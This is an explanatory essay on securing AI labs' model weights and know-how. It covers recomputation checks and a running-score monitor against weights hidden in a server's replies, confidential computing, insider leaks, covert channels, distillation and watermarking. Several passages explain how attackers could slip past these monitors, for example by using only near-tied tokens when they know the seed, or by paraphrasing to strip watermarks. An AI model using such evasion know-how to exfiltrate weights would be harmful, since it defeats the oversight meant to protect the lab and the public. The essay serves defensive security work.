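A company that sends its customers a terabyte of text a day cannot use a low cap. Its cap would have to allow about 12 megabytes per second, and a compromised server that filled all its traffic with weights could send out a one-terabyte model in a day. Raw weights would be easy to spot, so the server would more likely hide them in ordinary-looking replies. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes limiting this by recomputing some of the replies on another machine.

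Recomputation works because an honest server has very little choice about what it writes. The model gives each possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The server divides the score by a setting T, which controls how random the text is, adds a random number gᵢ, and picks the token with the highest total:

token = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ / T + gᵢ).

The random numbers come from a seed, a short starting value, so another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same token.

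A model rerun on the same input sometimes picks a different token because chips round their results, and adding the same numbers in another order can change the rounding. If two tokens are almost tied, this small difference can change which one the model picks. In the paper's experiments, about 2% of tokens could change this way. A compromised server can hide a message in its choices between nearly tied tokens, but a checker will notice if it picks a token that wasn't nearly tied.

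This gives a limit on the hidden message. If the checker would accept any of Aₜ tokens at position t, the reply can hide at most

Σₜ log₂ Aₜ bits.

If the checker accepts either of two tokens at 2% of positions and only one token everywhere else, a 500-token reply can hide about 10 bits, far below the one-kilobyte ceiling calculated earlier for an unchecked server.

The proposed system has three steps:

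1. The machine that handles customers' requests logs every prompt, reply and seed, and which version of the model answered.
2. An isolated verification server recomputes a random sample of the replies.
3. The lab's security team investigates if too many tokens look wrong.

Checking a reply is more efficient than generating it because the verification server already has the whole reply and can process every position in one pass, instead of writing one token at a time. For short texts, checking is roughly three to five times as efficient.

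The sample can also be small. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, the chance that n random replies include at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 99% at about 460 replies, however large the total. If only one reply in 10,000 contains hidden data, the lab has to check about 46,000 for the same chance. The lab may still fail to recognise a tampered reply in its sample, because a careful attacker stays within the near-ties.

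On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what the traffic could otherwise carry. With a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1%, but its list of results gives 0.01%. If the rate is per token, 1% means five false flags in a 500-token reply, while 0.01% means one in every 20 such replies.

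The limit holds only if the log is complete, the verification server is honest, and the attacker can't predict which replies the server will check. The attacker must also have no other way to get data out, such as varying the time between replies.

The seed also needs protection, because an attacker who can choose it could keep generating honest replies until one happens to carry the right message. In the paper's main threat model, outside users can choose the seed, but the appendix says the guarantees degrade sharply if an attacker can influence it. A lab should therefore generate the seeds itself, on a machine that the inference server doesn't control.

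A gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues could help with the log and the other ways out. All traffic would pass through a device that hashes the contents, rewrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender could use to hide messages, and evens out the timing. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it. The design is meant for treaties under which rival countries inspect each other's data centres, but a lab could use it to check its own servers.

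### Adding up weak evidence

A lab can't raise an alarm at the first mismatched token, because honest servers produce mismatches too. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 41% to 87% of honest replies contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model.

That paper's monitor looks at how close the tie was. If the best two tokens had nearly equal totals, rounding could easily explain the mismatch, but it is a poor explanation if the gap was wide. The monitor first estimates how often honest replies contain a wide mismatch, then keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each reply, it multiplies the score by

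1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the reply contains a wide mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, q is a cautious upper estimate of the honest rate, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts.

With q at 10% and λ at 5, the strongest reaction permitted, the monitor multiplies the score by 5.5 after a reply with a wide mismatch and halves it after any other reply. If the honest rate is 10%, the average factor is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If a compromised server produces wide mismatches much more often, the score climbs quickly.

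The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. On honest traffic, the chance that the score ever gets that high is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for a bad estimate of q raises this bound to 1%. The guarantee holds only while customers' prompts and the serving software resemble those used to estimate q, so a lab would have to recalibrate after a major update. The full version averages seven scores, each with its own definition of a wide gap.

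The researchers tested the monitor on four models, using 1,000 resampled streams per model and 250 replies per stream. It detected every attack by attackers who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. The token classifier from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* missed all these attacks and raised an alarm on every honest stream. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that paper didn't specify how to combine evidence from many tokens, and the researchers made the classifier raise an alarm at the first "dangerous" token.

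Attackers who knew the seed could use only the near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor still caught all of these attackers at 0.026 hidden bits per token, typically after 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none even at 0.030 bits, because that model's honest mismatches more often had wide gaps, which made the attackers harder to detect.

Recomputation limits how much of the output an attacker can use to hide data, but a cap on total output is still needed because the hidden capacity grows with traffic. Suppose a company's servers together produce 10 million tokens per second and each token can carry 0.03 hidden bits. That adds up to 37.5 kilobytes per second, enough to send out a terabyte in about ten months.

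Recomputation might become exact. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran several open models repeatedly and got results identical to the last bit whenever the chip type, software, number format and batch size (how many requests the chip processes together) stayed the same. Some routines for compressed weights were exceptions because they added numbers in an unpredictable order. Most of the four settings rarely change while a server is running, but the batch size often does, so the server would have to log it as one extra number for each step.

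A checker with this information could treat any mismatch as a failure instead of tolerating near-ties. But processing a whole reply in one pass also changes the rounding, so an exact check would probably lose the compute savings that approximate checks get from working this way. A lab could run the approximate check routinely and the exact one on replies that look suspicious.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

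Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the administrators of a rented server. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes the version in NVIDIA's recent graphics processors (GPUs), the type of chip mostly used to train and run models. This version encrypts data moving between the main processor and the GPUs, or between GPUs in the same protected group, and stops unauthorised software from reading the GPUs' memory.

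The key service described in the previous section could release the decryption key only to a machine with this protection. A cloud company's administrator could then run the machine without being able to copy the weights from its memory.

The weights are still unencrypted in the GPU's memory, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. Someone who can attach probes to the chip might be able to read them. Every machine also has to support the protection, since a single unprotected accelerator breaks it. Jain and colleagues say that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10% to 20% and that most inference runs without it. Their system, CloakLM, scatters the weights around the GPU's memory so that a thief who copies the raw contents can't easily reassemble the model. They aim to make theft harder and don't claim to make it impossible.

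Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or gets physical access to the hardware. They name three gaps in current products:

- NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on a protected part of the main processor to isolate memory and check code. The draft requires the accelerator to do both itself.
- Manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks.
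- Nothing stops an attacker from combining permitted operations into a forbidden one.

For example, one approved operation might copy a block of numbers into temporary memory, and another might send that memory's contents out as a result. The lab needs both, but together they can export the weights. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does something similar. Alternatively, the lab could merge the steps of each permitted job into larger programs and verify that these don't leak, alone or in combination. That avoids waiting for the chip companies but makes the software more complicated.

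Labs could wait years for these features, because manufacturers have to build them into the silicon. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge labs to negotiate while a chip is still being designed. Even with a perfect chip, labs would still need to limit output, because confidential computing protects the approved program from outsiders but doesn't control what the program sends them.

### What isolation costs

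The SL5 draft would make it much harder to train one model at several sites. A full gradient for a trillion-parameter model, at one byte per number, is as large as the model, so a single exchange would take about three years at 10 kilobytes per second. The draft would therefore send such exchanges on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether several encryption devices in series could secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. If so, a lab might be able to treat two distant enclaves as one.

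Research inside a single enclave would slow down as well. Suppose a researcher records a gigabyte of a model's internal activity. Sending it out at 10 kilobytes per second would take 28 hours, so she would have to analyse it inside, using programs she wrote in advance. Evaluations with fixed questions and short scores would lose little. Interpretability research would be harder, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have seen some of the data. Labs use interpretability to look for hidden aims in their models, so protecting the weights with strict isolation could hinder one kind of safety work.

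These burdens put pressure on a lab to grant exceptions. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses among the work still to do on its controls. An exception to an approval rule might expose one checkpoint for an afternoon, but giving one urgent project an unlimited connection would make the cap useless for everything else in the enclave. The paths a boundary permits can also have flaws, as OpenAI's July 2026 incident showed.

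Anthropic has a project to test how much network isolation it could tolerate. On 5 May 2026 it wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the project's first phase from 15 May to 30 September to work on broader security improvements.

On 19 October the company reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security. Most of the effort had gone into running workloads in trial environments to find out how much those environments would reduce productivity. The company hadn't focused on physical security to match, and it didn't publish the productivity results. It said it had begun putting some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run inference systems in isolated environments in the near future.

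The October update is compatible with the doubts from May. An inference server runs a small set of programs that change less often than research code, and it mostly sends out text, so it fits inside a boundary fairly well. Isolating a whole research organisation is much harder, and a successful inference prototype is only weak evidence that it can be done.

Time may be the bigger problem, because the group behind the SL5 draft wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, while Anthropic thinks its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. Isolated inference is the part of the design most likely to be ready by then, so labs would benefit from starting there and ordering the chips and buildings for the rest now.

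## Copying that no label follows

A bandwidth cap limits what leaves an enclave over the network. It doesn't stop a researcher from reading a result on her screen and writing it in a notebook at home. The notebook has no label, and no program could have blocked the copy.

Better software won't fix this, because the problem follows from three premises:

1. A copy has a label only if whatever made the copy attached one.
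2. People, cameras, microphones and machines outside the lab don't attach labels.
3. Anyone who may see or hear something can copy it by one of these means.

If all three are true, label tracking alone can't stop copying by people who may see or hear the item.

### Are the premises true?

The premise about how copies get labels is nearly true by definition, but it has a partial exception. A mail server could compare outgoing attachments with the lab's secret documents, recognise a photographed page and restore its label. This works only while the copy is passing through the lab's own systems, so it would miss a photo sent from a private phone to a home computer.

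The premise about people and devices is too broad. For example, nothing linked Linwei Ding's PDFs to the Google files whose text he had allegedly pasted into Apple's Notes app, but Google could have closed that gap with a laptop operating system that labels every process. The system would have labelled the Notes app secret as soon as it received the text, and then the PDFs as well. Attestation can extend the same rule to a partner's servers. Some colour photocopiers also refuse to copy banknotes.

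But a leaker needs only one device that ignores labels, and can buy one in any electronics shop. And nobody can install label tracking in a person's memory. So the premise holds for the machines a leaker would choose, even though it is false of machines in general.

The premise that anyone allowed to see something can copy it is the weakest of the three, because it depends on how much there is to copy. Someone typing five characters a second, day and night, would need more than 6,000 years to copy out a terabyte. Many people also use the weights without seeing them. For example, a researcher can run an approved program on a checkpoint and see only the resulting score.

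The argument therefore applies to whatever a person can take in or a device can record, such as a document, a conversation or a page of code. Labels are still useful for such material because they determine who gets to see it.

### How much a thief has to carry

A lab's secrets differ enormously in size. The figures below are illustrative and assume four bytes per token and one byte per parameter.

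| Asset | Size | Value of a partial copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | Low, unless the thief gets nearly all of it |
| A corpus of 15 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes | High, if the thief picks the right part |
| 100,000 examples written by experts, 1,000 tokens each | 400 megabytes | Roughly proportional to the number of examples |
| A training method | 3 kilobytes, about a page | High, since one idea may be enough |
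| A key that decrypts a checkpoint | 32 bytes | Almost none, but the whole key fits on a sticky note |

The corpus is the largest item, but most of it came from the public web, which a competitor can crawl for itself. The expensive part is the small share that the lab paid people to write or spent months selecting, and it fits on a memory stick.

The training method is the hardest to protect. An egress limit of 10 kilobytes per second would delay the theft of the weights by three years, but a page of text describing the method would get out in under a second. An employee can also explain the method in conversation. The method is worth less to a thief than the weights in one respect, because using it still takes chips, data and months of training. It also loses value as other labs discover it. But a lab can't replace a stolen method the way it could replace a stolen key.

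### People who remember

The lab can't label what its employees know, so it has to limit how many of them know each secret. If each person who knows a method has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 3% with 30 people and 95% with 3,000.

Some OpenAI employees had complained about wide access since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Five people familiar with the company's practices said staff took their concerns to its leaders and board. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could read details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and in the chat program Slack. In 2023 an outsider broke in and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI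 said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but that offers little reassurance if staff were discussing GPT-4 there.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another source told Reuters that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

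The two accounts are mostly compatible. A company can guard its weights closely while hundreds of people can read how it trains them. The complaints are about know-how, so saying that the weights are kept elsewhere only partly answers them.

Wide access also helps outsiders, who need to get into only one of many accounts. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and that they reached the shared repository. Reuters' sources thought the repository's complexity might once have put off attackers. An AI agent can now read through it and summarise the useful parts on a single page, which a person could remember.

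Labels can stay attached to an agent's summary at least until somebody reads it. If each project has its own list of readers, a lab can keep one repository and still stop an agent from giving every employee everything in it.

For the people who do need to know, the remaining defences are vetting, monitoring and contracts. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff, with stricter checks at each tier. In the top two, the checks include interviews with the employee and with people who know them. Employees in the top tier also face restrictions after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that a private company can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states, and they list government help as an open question.

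Keeping ideas secret hinders research in a way that keeping weights secret doesn't. Researchers get ideas from hearing about each other's work, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture for that reason. A lab that splits its staff into groups of thirty would probably have fewer leaks but also make fewer discoveries.

### A recorder behind a television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's staff found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Somebody had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Federal prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with illegally intercepting speech. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence plans to ask for a delay.

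The complaint alleges that he asked an internal productivity tool where OpenAI's leaders met, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). It also alleges that an account linked to his wife was used to ask a chatbot for help building such a device. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that the complaint includes a picture of him looking behind the television on 5 October, and that security staff found a similar recorder in his bag the same day.

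OpenAI recovered no files from the recorder's memory card. Prosecutors later said they had found hundreds of audio files on the engineer's computer, including dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI during September. He had allegedly used AI to transcribe recordings and uploaded some of the audio to Dropbox, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. OpenAI had concluded that the recorder had been installed only about two days before its staff found it. If the prosecutors are right that the recordings run throughout September, the recorder couldn't have made all of them in that time.

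It is unclear what, if anything, OpenAI lost. In November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that the engineer had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. A week later, at a bail hearing on 24 November, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports both statements. Both can be true, since an employee can have such material without stealing it. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

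Whatever the court decides, no label could follow information copied by the alleged method. Even if OpenAI had labelled every slide in the meeting, a recording of people discussing the slides would not inherit those labels, because it is a new file made on somebody else's device. Engadget also reports that investigators apparently found photographs on the engineer's phone of a partnership document marked "confidential". That label was still visible in the photographs, but a phone's camera doesn't check for labels before taking a picture.

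Labels could have helped more at an earlier stage. A court filing says the engineer used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. If only a few people had been allowed to read those documents, and the tool had applied the same restrictions to its answers, it would have refused his requests. A question about where a meeting room is would be harder to refuse, because honest employees routinely ask it. The records of his queries were still useful, because prosecutors cite them in the complaint.

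The other defences are physical. Thiergart and colleagues would put every computer that can reach the most sensitive material in a sealed, soundproofed area without windows or wireless devices. Visitors would enter through two interlocking doors and have an escort throughout. Soundproofing stops people next door from listening in, but it doesn't stop a recorder inside the room. The escorts and the rule that two cleared people must always be present are more relevant, because somebody has to plant the recorder. Blocking radio signals would also help, because the recorder couldn't transmit and whoever planted it would have to come back to collect it.

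These rules apply to areas that contain protected systems, which may not include a boardroom. The draft says the construction rules a lab needs depend on whether it wants to protect only its weights and encryption keys or its research methods too. A lab that wants to protect its methods has to treat conversations as protected material, so it has to build some of its meeting rooms to these rules.

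### Messages in timing and load

Programs can also copy information without writing it anywhere. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson described a customer who lets somebody else's program process private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's files and messages isn't enough, because it might encode the data in the customer's bill, if the owner sees a copy. It might also vary how heavily it uses the machine, while another program measures the slowdown. Lampson called this last route a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information.

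Suppose one job on a server is allowed to read a secret key, and another is allowed to send messages to the internet. The first job can leak the key by either working hard or sitting idle in each hundredth of a second. The second job times its own calculations to tell which, and so receives up to 100 bits per second. A tracker finds nothing to label, because the second job has read only a clock. Unlike an implicit flow, this leak doesn't involve the first job storing a value.

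A covert channel running at 100 bits per second would take about 2,500 years to leak a terabyte, but under three seconds to leak a 256-bit key. Covert channels are therefore mainly a threat to keys and other short secrets. But a thief who already has an encrypted copy of the checkpoint may need only the key.

The lab could add random delays so that the second job often misreads the signal. This helps less than one might expect, because the sender can repeat itself. If noise flips each bit with probability p, the share of the original rate that still gets through is

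C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

With 10% of the bits wrong, C is 0.53, so the key takes about five seconds. Even with 45% wrong, which is close to pure guessing, C is 0.007 and the key takes about six minutes. A lab that relies on this defence has to add so much noise that the machine becomes unpleasant to use.

It is better to keep the two jobs apart. The scheduler can do this by checking each job's label and never placing a secret job on the same machine as a public one. Labelling whole machines, as a weight enclave does, removes most of these channels inside the boundary. The timing of traffic that crosses the boundary can still leak information, so the traffic gateway described in the previous section evens it out.

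### Signals that escape from hardware

Electronic equipment gives off weak radio signals as its currents change, and its power use varies with what it is doing. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that somebody outside a building could use fairly cheap equipment to reconstruct the picture on a computer screen inside from the screen's emissions. Governments call the measures that protect against such leaks TEMPEST.

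Software cannot check the radio signals and variations in power use that equipment gives off, because no program sends them. Thiergart and colleagues apply TEMPEST rules to the protected areas of a lab. Shielding keeps radio signals inside, power conditioning equipment hides variations in power use, and all equipment connects by cable. The racks in weight enclaves get additional shielding.

The lab can use labels to decide which machines belong in shielded rooms, which matters because these rooms are expensive and hard to add to a finished building. A label can't protect a document that an employee opens on an unshielded laptop in a café, so the system that holds the document has to block its transfer to that laptop.

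### Training on a lab's answers

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. It is a normal technique that labs use to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a company can also use it to copy a competitor's model without breaking into anything. The company asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. The lab that owns the original model has deliberately declassified each reply, and its labels do not follow the replies onto the customer's machine.

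In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI warned about this in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, over millions of requests and probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

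According to the agencies, the companies spread their requests over many routes, including cloud providers, resellers that strip out users' details, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a lab blocks one route, the companies' software switches to another. The companies also test the quality of the replies to find out whether the lab is tampering with them.

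The White House had made a similar accusation in an April memo, which the Chinese embassy called "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms earlier in the year.

The advisory contains at least one mistake. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. Neither model could have helped train R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details, though it doesn't refute the general accusation, which the labs themselves had made.

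The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, and the volume of data alone doesn't show whether they are right. Ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek reported training its V3 model. But fine-tuning uses far less data than the first stage of training, and a few billion tokens of good reasoning could matter a lot at that stage. Ten billion tokens take up about 40 gigabytes, or 4% of a terabyte checkpoint, and they leave the lab as ordinary traffic that customers have paid for.

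A lab can still use labels to decide which outputs to release. The agencies say the companies try to extract a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. A lab can label that reasoning secret and release only the answer, though this makes it harder for customers to check the working. The lab can also record which account received each reply, to connect accounts that are working through the same set of questions.

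The agencies also recommend watching for suspicious use, sharing information between companies, and subtly changing the replies sent to suspected distillers to make those replies less useful for training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs such as an account that runs around the clock or a new subscription that immediately reaches its usage limit. It adds that a lab can quietly route suspects to a weaker model.

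Secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers is risky for honest customers. Say a lab has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to distillers. A detector that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand will flag 900 distillers and about 10,000 honest customers. About eleven in twelve flagged accounts would therefore belong to honest customers, some of whom might be using the answers for medicine or engineering. A lab should want much stronger evidence than a usage pattern before it changes any replies. Asking suspected customers to verify their identity does less damage if the suspicion is wrong.

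### Marks that survive copying

The labels in earlier sections are stored alongside the data. A mark can instead be part of the content, so that anyone who copies the content copies the mark too. The mark can help the lab recognise its own material later, but it can't block anything, because the thief's machine won't check it.

The simplest such mark is different wording for different readers. If a memo has five places where either of two phrases would do, the lab can make 32 versions, enough to give each of thirty readers a unique one. The differences survive a photograph or careful retyping. A leak that quotes only two of the five places narrows the search to about eight people, and a summary in new words doesn't narrow it at all. Even a perfect match shows only whose copy got out, because an intruder may have been using that reader's account.

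A canary string is a random sequence of characters that a lab plants in a file and that should appear nowhere else. The lab can search the web for it. Benchmark makers already put canary strings in their test files so AI developers can find the files and keep them out of training data.

A canary can also show that somebody trained a model on the file. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, rank the planted string against all N strings that the lab might have planted instead, from the one the model finds most likely to the one it finds least likely. They define

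exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank.

If a planted string ranks first among a million possible strings, its exposure is about 20 bits. Because the lab chose the string at random, the chance of a false positive, in which a model never trained on the file ranks that string first, is one in a million.

Models rarely memorise text that occurs only once in their training data. *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) reports reliable detection of random strings in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, if the strings occurred at least 90 times in its training data. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) reports worse results for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Sequences that occurred 100 times were undetectable. Longer ones that occurred many more times gave a detection score (AUC) of 0.75, where 0.5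 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is far too weak to support an accusation. A canary is therefore better at protecting a large dataset, where the lab can plant it hundreds of times, than a single secret document. However, a thief who notices the repeated string can delete it.

### Watermarks in a model's replies

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In the best-known scheme, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), a secret key and the preceding token divide the vocabulary into a "green" part and a "red" part at each position, and the server nudges the model towards green tokens. A reader notices nothing. Someone with the key counts the green tokens, G, in a text of T tokens. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green each time, they calculate

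z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Ordinary text has a z near 0. With γ at one half, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z of 4.2. Ordinary text exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000, which is rare enough for checking one suspicious document. But a lab that scanned a billion web pages at that threshold would get about 30,000 false alarms, so it would need a higher threshold. At 7, it would expect no false alarms.

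A text watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, so it survives retyping, a screenshot or somebody reading the text aloud, but thorough paraphrasing removes it. It is also weak where the model has little choice of words, as in a short piece of code or a list of dates.

Watermarks are useful against distillation because a student model trained on watermarked text picks up some of the pattern. Subliminal learning also leaves traces of a teacher in its students, but with a watermark the lab chooses the trace and knows how to test for it. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on instructions that a watermarked model had written. With the student's weights, a tester could detect the training even when only 5% of the text carried the watermark. A model that hadn't been trained on watermarked text would have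 less than a one in 100,000 chance of scoring as high.

All six companies in the agencies' advisory have released models with downloadable weights, so a lab could often run this version of the test. But a company that expects the test can try to defeat it. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed the inherited pattern either by paraphrasing the training text to target the watermark or by cancelling the pattern as the student writes its answers. The second method kept the benefit of the distillation and needed little extra computation. A negative test is therefore weak evidence that a company did not distil.

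A positive test can also mislead, because a model can train on marked text by accident. Customers post chatbot replies on forums, in code repositories and on their own websites, and anyone who crawls the web will collect some of them. The false-positive rate doesn't account for this, since it covers only models that never trained on the marked text. To tell a distillation campaign from an ordinary crawl, a lab could give each group of accounts a different watermark key and check which group's pattern appears in the student model. The lab would then know which accounts to close, but only after its competitor had trained the model.
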